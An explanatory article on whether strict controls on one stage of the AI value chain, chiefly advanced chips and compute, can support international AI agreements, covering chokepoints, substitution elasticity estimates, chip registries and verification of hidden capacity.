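# Is strict governance of one part of the AI value chain useful for international AI agreements?

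## What is claimed when people say that governing one part is useful?

The AI value chain is the sequence of stages through which AI systems are made and distributed. A few firms build the machines that make advanced chips. Others make the chips, install them in data centres, train models on them, and sell or give away the models. An international agreement on AI, meaning one between at least two states, could set rules for the whole chain or for a single stage. Some researchers argue that strict rules at one stage, most often advanced chips or the largest training runs, could achieve much of what rules at every stage would.

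### One model, from chip to user

Making GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, involved every stage of the AI value chain. The earliest stage is equipment. Advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names only one maker of these machines, the Dutch firm ASML, and counts three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory. Stages like these are chokepoints because every route to the product passes through them and few actors control them. Despite the word "chain", *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes an industry that does not form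 a single line, and cites an OECD finding that semiconductor production can take more than a thousand process steps.

Nvidia designed the chips for Astra. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there were more than 100,000 of them in a post that The Next Web (2026) reported. The data centre builder Crusoe built the campus in Abilene, Texas. To compare stocks of different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, units of capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, an older model. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. If each chip used no more power than an H100, 100,000 chips would therefore need about 100 megawatts, and a facility of that size is hard to hide.

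OpenAI used those chips for the training run, the computation that produces a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. The run was the company's largest so far, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). After training, developers usually adjust the weights in a shorter phase called fine-tuning.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it took. *EngGPT2* (2026) shows the calculation for a far smaller model. For the main phase of training, it multiplies an average speed of 65.52 trillion operations per second by 235,000 chip-hours and by 3,600 seconds per hour, which gives 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. Including the later phases, training took 5.7 × 10²² FLOP and about 250,000 chip-hours, and cost an estimated €500,000. An agreement can set a compute threshold in FLOP, above which its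 rules apply.

OpenAI first deployed Astra to a limited set of organisations. It later extended access to paying ChatGPT users and offered the model through its own programming interface and Amazon Web Services, according to Fox Business's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Each answer a user gets requires inference, which means running the finished model. OpenAI can apply rules at the point of use as long as inference happens on machines that it or a cloud partner controls. For example, according to Astra's system card, which documents OpenAI's safety testing, the model can refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk.

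The chain can also end with no company between the model and its user. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its V4 model under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy and modify them. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, so it takes powerful hardware to run. But anyone with that hardware and a copy of the weights can run it.

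Stages nearer the equipment are upstream, and stages nearer the user are downstream. Chips are upstream of training, and training is upstream of use.

### The claim and its five examples

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025, devote about a page to the idea. They write that strict decisions at one level of the chain may "substantially change the governance problem for downstream levels". Upstream controls can shape which actors are able to take part further down. They can also simplify verification, which in the report means any process that lets member states assess each other's compliance. Five examples follow, in rough order from least to most speculative:

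1. Controls on AI chips, and on the technology for making them, can shape which actors reach a given level of capability.
2. Sufficient control of chips specialised for inference could ensure that only verified models run at large scale.
3. Control of training data, or robust "unlearning" (the removal of knowledge from a model), might yield models that are verifiably safer and so suitable for open release and wide use.
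4. Strict governance of model creation can prevent the copying of important models, keep developers from creating models with robust chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons capabilities, and put models beyond a certain size out of reach.
5. Internet browsers could check certificates for every AI tool they interact with, much as they already check for secure connections to websites.

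The passage describes only possible effects. It reports no test and no case in which such a rule had the effect described, and its footnotes substantially qualify the claims. Today's AI chips are fairly general-purpose, so a separate class of inference chips that governments could control is partly a guess about the future. Tracking would miss many chips already in circulation, though Harack and colleagues think that covering a substantial and growing share could still matter. On training data, they say it is unclear whether even a capable team could make current models robustly safe in this way.

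The browser example doesn't fit neatly with the rest because browsers are at the user's end of the chain. Like chip controls, though, it involves a chokepoint, since most people reach the web through a handful of programs. Proposals for international agreements concentrate on hardware instead because compute, the computing power behind AI, is detectable, needed in large amounts, easy to count and produced by few firms, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

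### Useful for what?

In their heading, Harack and colleagues claim only that strict governance of one part "can be useful". They do not call it sufficient, and they describe upstream rules as "too blunt to solve every governance problem". For example, a professional testing a network's defences and a criminal trying to break in may put the same question to a model, and the model cannot distinguish them. Rules about how developers build the model cannot separate the two cases either, because that requires knowing who is asking and why.

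*Beyond Training* (2026) similarly concludes from its reading of the literature that governing AI through the firms that supply computing power is "necessary but insufficient", because people can run open-weight models without relying on a few large cloud providers.

Usefulness is easily confused with sufficiency. Showing that a limit on chips leaves DeepSeek's published weights in circulation proves that the limit is insufficient, not that it is useless. Whether a limit is useful also depends on what it is compared with. Almost any restraint that works will look useful compared with no agreement at all. A harder test considers what states and firms would do in response, and it has to count displacement, the shift of activity from the governed part of the chain to an ungoverned one.

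Four measures can make the comparison more definite. The most direct is the number of actors able to build dangerous systems. By this measure, a limit is useful if fewer states, firms or groups can reach a given capability than could without it. Only a handful of organisations could pay for a training run like Astra's, while anyone with half a million euros and some skill could do one like EngGPT2's. The number of able actors will also change over time. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that, as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls, more actors become able to violate an agreement.

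Another claimed benefit is easier verification. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a narrow chip supply chain makes new chips easier to track and leaves fewer facilities to monitor. Compute is also finite, so the more of a country's chips its counterparts can account for, the less compute it can have left for anything forbidden, as Harack and colleagues note. This estimate is only as accurate as the known total, which omits any hidden capacity (chips or data centres that the monitors do not know about). Information that proves compliance can also expose a state's secrets or weaknesses. This transparency-security trade-off is milder for a rule about how a state arranges its chips than for a rule about what it computes on them.

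A limit may also slow a determined state without stopping it. Harack and colleagues use "inhibit" for this, meaning to raise the cost, time or complexity of making a model above the limit, without the certainty of a ban. The delay may be worth a lot if people use it for safety research or to reach a better agreement, but rather little otherwise.

The last measure of usefulness is earlier warning of what a rival is doing. This overlaps with verification but goes further, since a state may want to know about a rival's build-up even when it breaks no rule. In nuclear verification, how often inspectors must look depends partly on "breakout time", the time a state would need to produce a weapon. Timing also matters for AI, because if inspectors examine a training run only after it ends, a state can finish a forbidden model before anyone catches it. Examining the training plan beforehand would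 give warning in time to prevent this, provided that the state declared the run.

### Strict is not the same as wide

A rule counts as strict here if it has few exemptions, someone checks compliance, and breaches have consequences. Koopmanschap and Barten use the word more narrowly. Above their "strict" thresholds, an agreement prohibits an activity outright, and above their "regulated" thresholds, it requires a licence or monitoring. Under the broader definition used here, a licensing rule can also be strict.

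Width is separate from strictness and refers to how many stages, actors and uses the rules cover. The Biological Weapons Convention is wide but not strict, because it prohibits a whole class of weapons but has no verification protocol. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes strict rules for hardware, under which any set of AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

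Their draft also governs training, so it is not a pure one-part agreement. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors them from 10²², according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals. EngGPT2's run would fall between these thresholds, so it would be permitted but monitored. A rule that covers one stage can therefore still affect many people if its threshold is low. Harack and colleagues observe that exempting weaker hardware, such as the graphics chips in gaming computers, would make an agreement much easier to put into practice but would leave a significant proportion of AI work ungoverned, at least at first.

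These proposals are least developed on what should happen after a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis once a violation is detected and leave the response open. Harack and colleagues set most forms of enforcement aside, although they accept that states need enforcement as well as verification to sustain cooperation. They discuss building some enforcement into the hardware, for instance with chips that will not run a workload without a licence. Such chips can block a forbidden computation before it runs, but that does not settle how a government should respond to a rival that has left the agreement and kept its chips.

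### An agreed limit and a denial

It also matters whom a rule binds. Under an agreed limit, each party accepts a restriction on itself and, if the limit is strict, some means for the others to check it. A denial, such as the United States' controls on exports of advanced chips to China, is one state withholding goods from another that has promised nothing and has no obligation to accept inspections.

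The same measures can serve both agreed limits and denial. The control regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe includes a presumption against sending chips to anyone outside it, so a limit agreed among some states may deny chips to the rest. *The Closing Window* presents denial as a way to prepare for a later agreement. It recommends that governments let chip-making equipment spread only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime, so that fewer factories would need monitoring.

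The chip example in Harack and colleagues fits both cases, since hardware controls can affect who reaches a given capability whether or not the excluded party consents. But the two cases differ on the yardsticks. A denial can reduce the number of capable actors and slow a rival down, but it gives no right to inspect the rival's data centres, so any gain in verification or warning has to come from intelligence work or from the goods themselves. A strict agreed limit gives that right, but both sides have to be willing. The US and China have so far agreed to talk and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents, and the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* do not expect the talks to take up comprehensive governance.

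## Why could control of one input restrain the finished AI system?

An agreement on chips contains no rule about what a model may do. It can restrain the model anyway if the model depends on chips in the right way. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. The input is necessary. Nobody can make the product without it.
2. The input is hard to replace. More of everything else does not make up for less of it.
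3. Outsiders can observe who has the input, and how much.
4. Someone can deny the input to those who break the rules.
5. Few suppliers make it, so few have to cooperate.

If all five premises hold, whoever controls the input can also limit the AI systems made with it. Restricting an input reduces output only if the input is necessary and hard to replace. The other three premises concern whether states can impose a limit at all. Electricity, for example, is necessary for every AI system and nothing can replace it, but many companies generate it and every household uses it, so rationing it would not be a workable way to restrain AI. Skilled researchers are also necessary, at least for now, but governments can't measure talent well or stop people from thinking.

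Harack and colleagues also draw on the theory of war to argue that states can make sturdier agreements about the "roots" of power, such as coal and steel, than about power itself, such as tanks. They add that rules about how states produce AI systems will suit more possible futures than rules about particular uses, since nobody yet knows how AI will affect military affairs.

### Compute against data and algorithms

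Compute is the input usually proposed for control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, with a concentrated supply chain.

Compute is detectable because advanced AI needs so much of it in one place. The data centres that house large clusters of chips draw many megawatts, and they can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. Their builders also need permits and an allocation of power. But a state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and an outsider who finds the building still doesn't know which computations run there.

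Compute is excludable because a developer has to own or rent chips, and whoever holds the chips can cut off everyone else's access. Two users also cannot use the same capacity at once. Compute is fairly simple to quantify because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, their memory and the rate at which they exchange data. Concentration strengthens the other three properties, and newcomers cannot end it quickly. For instance, the lithography machines used to make advanced chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

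Data and algorithms are different because people can copy them. Once someone has downloaded a paper or a dataset, deleting the original doesn't remove their copy, and making another costs almost nothing. Intellectual property law and contracts slow copying, but they work poorly across borders. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Companies can keep their methods secret for a time, but employees and hackers can take them.

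Sastry and colleagues rate each input on the four properties, and only compute scores "high" on all of them. Data scores low on detectability and concentration of supply, and medium on the rest. Algorithms score low on detectability and excludability, and medium on the other two. The trained model itself, which is what people worry about, scores high on concentration because few organisations can make one. But it scores low on detectability and quantifiability, which is a good reason to act before the model exists. The ratings are judgements, and Sastry and colleagues concede that their focus on deep learning, which uses unusually large amounts of compute for AI, biases them towards finding compute important.

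The four properties support the premises about observation, denial and supply, but they don't establish that compute is hard to replace. Sastry and colleagues point out that the general performance of language models improves predictably as developers use more compute, and that the first groups to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had a lot of compute or had grants from those who did. So a shortage of compute holds developers back, but this evidence doesn't show how far better methods or more researchers could make up for it.

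### How much does a cut in compute reduce output?

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, the inputs only work in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. Below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of one eventually holds back the whole product. Above 1 they are substitutes. A standard formula turns this into numbers:

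Y = (0.5 Cʳ + 0.5 Lʳ)^(1/r)

Here Y is output, C is compute and L is all other inputs, such as researchers, data and better methods. The elasticity is 1/(1 − r). Y, C and L all start at 1. Suppose an agreement cuts C to 0.1.

| Elasticity | Output if L stays at 1 | Highest output that any amount of L can reach | L needed to bring output back to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | impossible |
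| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | impossible |
| 0.83 | 0.28 | 3.2 | about 81 |
| 1 | 0.32 | no limit | 10 |
| 2 | 0.43 | no limit | about 2.8 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/L). With C at 0.1, that is 1/(5 + 0.5/L). If L stays at 1, output is 1/5.5, or about 0.18. As L grows, output approaches a limit of 1/5, or 0.2. At an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to the square root of C × L, so ten times as much L restores output to 1. At an elasticity of 2, less than three times as much L is enough.

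At first, the cut sets AI development back in every row. The rows differ much more once states and firms respond by hiring people, collecting data and improving their methods. If the elasticity is low, the parties to an agreement could monitor only the chips, because no other input would lift a violator above the ceiling. This makes a one-part regime attractive, since people can copy and hide the other inputs. If the elasticity is high, the same limit mainly adds cost and delay, so the parties would also have to monitor the other inputs or keep tightening the limit on compute.

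An elasticity below 1 does not guarantee a useful ceiling, because the ceiling falls in proportion to compute but may start very high. At an elasticity of 0.83, the ceiling after a tenfold cut in compute is still 3.2 times the original level, so a developer could recover completely, though only with about 81 times as much of every other input. Full recovery from a tenfold cut is impossible only when the elasticity is below about 0.77.

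These figures also depend on the equal weights of 0.5, which were chosen for convenience. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. It also shows that, if companies minimise their costs, an input's share of spending indicates how strongly output responds to it. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, then at an elasticity of 1 a developer would need a hundred times as much L, rather than ten times, to offset the tenfold cut.

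### Compute in the training run and in research

AI developers can substitute for compute at two points. The first is the training run that produces the finished model. Cunningham and colleagues treat a model's capability as depending on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a tenfold gain in efficiency exactly offsets a tenfold cut in compute, as in the table's row for an elasticity of 1.

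They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Based on the relationship they use between compute and the index, a tenfold cut in training compute with unchanged methods would lower a model's score by about 15 points. That is a little under a year of progress at the historical growth rates they cite for training compute and efficiency combined. A single tenfold cut would therefore help an agreement meant to delay AI progress less than it sounds, unless the cut also slowed later growth.

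Simple multiplication may make compute look easier to replace than it is. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that some improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of compute than when they train with little. A strict limit on compute could therefore make some existing methods less valuable, as well as reducing the compute available to use them.

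A limit on chips would also hinder the search for better methods that could substitute for them, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, which in this estimate include any training that did not feed into a public product. How much a limit would hinder research depends on how easily research labour can replace experimental compute (the elasticity of substitution), which several economists have tried to estimate.

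### Estimates of the real elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to estimate this elasticity from AI companies' own behaviour. Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could set off runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips. In that scenario labour grows rapidly while compute stays fixed, which is the reverse of a treaty's problem, but the same elasticity governs both. In their model, how fast algorithms improve depends on research effort, which combines compute and labour through a formula like the one above. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Progress can then run away only if ideas become easier to find as methods advance, which they consider fairly implausible.

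Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They measured how much research compute per employee rose as compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A rise more than proportional to the change in relative prices suggests that companies can easily use compute in place of people.

This method gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes them strong substitutes. But frontier models keep growing, so a test at close to full size takes more compute every year. A second estimate replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, and the elasticity dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An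 elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The gap comes from how prices changed. A unit of compute got cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment got more expensive, and in both cases companies' spending on compute grew faster than their other spending. A shift in spending towards an input suggests substitutes if the input got cheaper and complements if it got more expensive.

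Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimates would still hold if the true share was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time. Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier estimate could be "badly wrong" because the assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant. The assumption also puts the same training-compute series on both sides of the frontier regression, so the very close fit they report is partly automatic.

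The higher estimate, 2.58, is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes, though 0.89 is too close to 1 to be distinguished from it. In the simple formula, a developer with a tenth of the compute would need about 2.5 times as much L to recover at an elasticity of 2.58 and about 24 times as much at 0.89, while at zero no amount of L would be enough.

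Others have borrowed estimates from older industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, starts from an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, a figure Epoch AI had used. If research labour and compute are given equal weight, unlimited labour could make AI software improve only about six times faster than today. If compute were then cut tenfold, the maximum would fall to just under 0.6 times today's speed, so a limit on chips would slow progress however many researchers a state hired.

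Forethought doubts that manufacturing is a good guide. The usual estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, so they are weak evidence about changes of several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. And AI researchers can do things that a washing-machine factory can't, such as test an idea on a small model first. Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, but this is based on informal reasoning and conversations with AI researchers about how fast progress could go.

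One of Forethought's arguments does bear directly on Whitfill and Wu's result of zero. Over ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were irreplaceable, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. This is decent evidence against an elasticity of zero for frontier experiments, but not evidence that researchers can do without compute, because total compute rose enormously over the same decade.

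Later work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that the ideal test would give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, but this is expensive. A cheaper test would use AI labour in place of human labour, and the cheapest would ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, also concluded that the debate needs experiments because its data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* described experimental compute as a possible strong complement to research labour, but left that bottleneck out of its model.

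Automation strengthens the case for controlling chips. The formula lets L grow freely while C stays low, which is reasonable for human researchers, but AI researchers run on chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI workers equals the compute available for inference, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency and divided by the compute each worker needs. A tenfold cut in chips therefore also cuts the number of AI workers tenfold. If AI systems did all the research, both inputs would shrink tenfold and research effort would fall to a tenth at any elasticity, until better methods let each chip do more. A state could still avoid this loss by using human researchers, but only to the extent that they remain competitive.

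### Will compute stay necessary?

The most serious objection to this argument is that an input which is necessary today may not stay necessary. Older approaches to AI, such as classical planning, used far less compute than deep learning does, and a future approach might too. An agreement could hasten that change by giving developers a reason to look for such an approach. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists ways around a compute shortage, including better extrapolation from small experiments, approaches that rely less on compute, and algorithmic progress that needs no experiments.

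Economists also tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods. One possible explanation, which Forethought attributes to the economist Charles Jones, is that producers who suddenly have more workers cannot use them well at first but eventually invent processes that suit the new mix of inputs. If the same holds when compute becomes scarce, a limit on compute would restrain developers less over time as they adapt their methods to it.

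Harack and colleagues reply that all AI runs on hardware, whatever the paradigm, and that chips built for AI greatly outperform other kinds. They therefore expect hardware governance to stay relevant even if AI methods or the costs of inputs change. They make an important exception for consumer graphics chips, the best of which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. An agreement might have to cover these too, or require manufacturers to limit the chips' AI performance. They also try to make their verification proposals work even if algorithms improve rapidly and training can be spread over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

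The reply is correct that compute is necessary, but an agreement depends on dangerous systems needing a *large amount* of it, and the fact that all AI runs on hardware doesn't guarantee this. A dangerous model that ran on a gaming computer would still need a chip, just as it would need electricity, but millions of people already own such a chip and satellites wouldn't detect it. The other premises can therefore fail even though compute is strictly necessary.

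To protect privacy and ordinary users, Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from controls and having governments periodically review which technologies they control. But if dangerous systems came to need only small amounts of compute, governments would have to choose between monitoring ordinary people's computers and leaving those systems outside the agreement.

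## How would an agreement on chips alone work, and what would it miss?

The simplest agreement on chips alone would require only that every advanced AI chip be in a registered data centre in a member state. It would not limit what the data centre's owner computes there. To enforce the agreement, the parties would have to control where new chips go and find the chips that already exist. Controlling new chips looks feasible today because few firms can make them. Finding existing chips is harder, and it gets more difficult as the compute needed for a dangerous system falls.

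### From the factory to a registered data centre

TSMC usually prints the processor on ASML's machines and packages it with high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, has no rival at a comparable scale or yield. A manufacturer then builds the chips into servers, and a data centre operator installs them.

A handful of governments could start a regime for AI chips, because many steps in the supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, and these firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with the nuclear industry, where each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A chip regime would also have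 few products to track. Belfield cites an estimate, made with Sastry and colleagues, that state-of-the-art AI chips are less than 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten combine three measures for new chips. Officials track each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. Governments refuse transfers out of the regime by default, so an exporter has to win an exception. The same rule applies to chip-making equipment. Any factory whose output officials cannot track has to stop production.

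Belfield describes a registry that tracks each chip by a unique identifier until someone destroys it. Producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. At first, reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough for a minimal registry. These reports would cover much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the last four companies and Oracle, all American, together own over 70 percent of it. But dozens of smaller cloud firms also hold chips, and someone trying to divert chips would have a strong reason to buy through one of them.

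The registry also creates a chain of custody. If a chip disappears, the last holder on record is responsible, so each firm has a reason to check its customers. These records would be more informative than the sales figures available to outsiders. Epoch AI explains that chip vendors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips.

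Auditors would need to check only a random sample of the registered chips. Suppose a company has registered a million chips and 10,000 of them are gone. If auditors pick 300 entries at random and ask to see the chips, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Belfield similarly expects random audits to catch diversion, because anyone diverting chips for a frontier training run would need so many. But this method cannot find chips that were never registered.

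A check on the chip itself could back up the records. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Diverting a chip from Europe to China would add tens of milliseconds, not the few microseconds Belfield gives, so the check is easier than he suggests. However, manufacturers would have to build such features into future chips, and many chips already sold don't have them.

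If tracking failed, governments could stop the production of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because there are so few factories, packaging plants and memory producers to shut. They also think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, because such a plant is so large and complex. But their analysis is purely technical and leaves out the legal and commercial obstacles, which would be enormous for a shutdown of TSMC. They also don't explain how the United States and China would each check that the other enforces the rules at home.

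### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would use control over new chips to influence what states do with them. It is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose Article III restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. A new International AI Agency would develop safeguards for frontier AI and monitor compliance. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later met the standard could buy chips again.

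Belfield proposes four phases. Governments would first set up chip identifiers and a registry, then add a chain of custody and random audits, and then require security features on the chips. One such feature would make a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed certificate. Another would limit the speed of connections between chips, so that nobody could join them into a cluster big enough for frontier training. The agency's members would withhold chips from non-member states only in the last phase. Belfield expects the United States and its allies to strengthen their export controls in any case, so they could put most of these measures in place before deciding whether to have an agreement.

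The agreement covers more than chips, since the agency's safeguards also apply to training and the security of models. But it relies on a single stage of the value chain for enforcement.

Belfield gives two reasons why other states would join. A government that regulates its own AI companies will not want a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven, to undercut it. And once the regime exists, even a reluctant state will want to join to keep its access to chips. He argues that a state cannot avoid this pressure by hoarding chips, because newer generations soon make them uncompetitive.

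The argument about hoarding holds only for a state that wants to stay at the frontier, which needs a steady supply of new chips. Older chips can still do the same calculations after better ones come out, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, so many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. A state that lost access to new chips could keep training any model its existing chips could handle. The threat of a cut-off is therefore much weaker against a state that only wants a model with some fixed, dangerous capability than against one that wants to lead the field.

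Belfield concedes that the agreement would have drawbacks. It would encourage smuggling, research into methods that need less compute, and efforts to build rival supply chains. Critics could also complain, as they often do about the NPT, that it unfairly divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those forbidden to. Big importers without effective rules for frontier AI, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent losing chips. China might see the agreement as another hostile act.

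Belfield answers most of these objections by arguing that the export controls already have the same drawbacks. The controls cut China off from advanced chips, he argues, whereas the agreement would offer it a way to regain access. This is a reasonable defence if the agreement is compared with the status quo of 2024, when he wrote, but it assumes that the controls would otherwise stay in place and that China would value the offer. Belfield thinks that an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one with it, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to the controls and fears of espionage. In that case, the agreement would restrain China only by denying it chips, much as the controls do.

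### Which part of enforcement fails first?

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there is enough computing capacity to violate an agreement, it has to be under control. They divide this task into three problems:

- **Uncontrolled acquisition:** all new chips have to go into monitored facilities.
- **Hidden capacity:** inspectors have to find existing chips outside those facilities and either bring them in or dismantle them.
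- **Escape:** nobody may use the monitored chips to violate the agreement.

An agreement with no rule about computation doesn't address escape, because no use of a registered chip would count as misuse. Such an agreement could still restrain AI by limiting how many chips exist. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production. Without such a limit, the parties need rules about what people may do with the chips, and the agreement then covers training or use as well.

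In principle, preventing escape is the easiest of the three problems to solve. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips. Tamper-proof cameras, sensors on power and network cables, and security features on the chips would monitor activity between inspections, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared computations to check that the results match. If doubts remained, the operator would have to switch the hardware off and let inspectors confirm that it stayed off. Several of these tools are unfinished, but an operator can cut the power to a building without them.

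The compute needed for a violation will probably fall as methods improve, and this affects the three problems differently. Inspectors monitor each registered chip, so they can watch a hundred chips as well as a hundred thousand, although costs rise as more actors become able to cheat. Tracking new chips also works at any scale, in principle, because it starts at the factory. However, it can miss chips made in secret, and a secret factory would be easier to build if older and simpler chips became sufficient for a violation. The factory would still be larger and easier to spot than the data centre that used its chips.

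Hidden capacity is different because it gets harder to find as it shrinks. A smaller data centre uses less power, employs fewer people and looks more like other buildings, and there are many more buildings of its size to search. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this to be the first problem that becomes unsolvable. If it does, the regime will cover only the compute that states choose to disclose.

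States would declare most of their chips on joining. If all new chips then went into monitored facilities, inspectors would have to find the chips that states hadn't declared only once. Yet two of the eight proposals include no measure for finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that existing proposals pay more attention to escape than to detection, but they don't recommend that all researchers switch to detection, because progress there may be harder.

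### How many chips are unaccounted for?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI also estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 percent of the world's total. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

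Most of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents probably have ordinary owners. According to Epoch AI, the most important are likely to be "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centre capacity. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that would be about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the 3.36 million. Universities, national laboratories and companies that buy their own chips have some of the rest.

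However, the total of 20.2 million is not accurate enough to show whether a million chips are missing, because an error of 5 percent would be about a million. Epoch AI says that most of its 90 percent confidence intervals for chip sales span about a factor of two, and its data cover only the five largest chip designers. Sales records can help investigators decide where to look, but they can't prove that a state has no hidden chips.

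Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had identified facilities housing only 15 percent of the 20.2 million, although it was looking only for large facilities. Some of the rest may not have been in any data centre yet. Epoch estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were operating, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. The other 4 million or so would be in warehouses, in transit or awaiting installation.

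The stock has grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which lists findings up to November 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months. The total computing power of all chips sold so far rose 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 would have become about 40 million by the end of September 2026. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped Google's AI chips, called TPUs, with a capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the number Koopmanschap and Barten thought might be unaccounted for.

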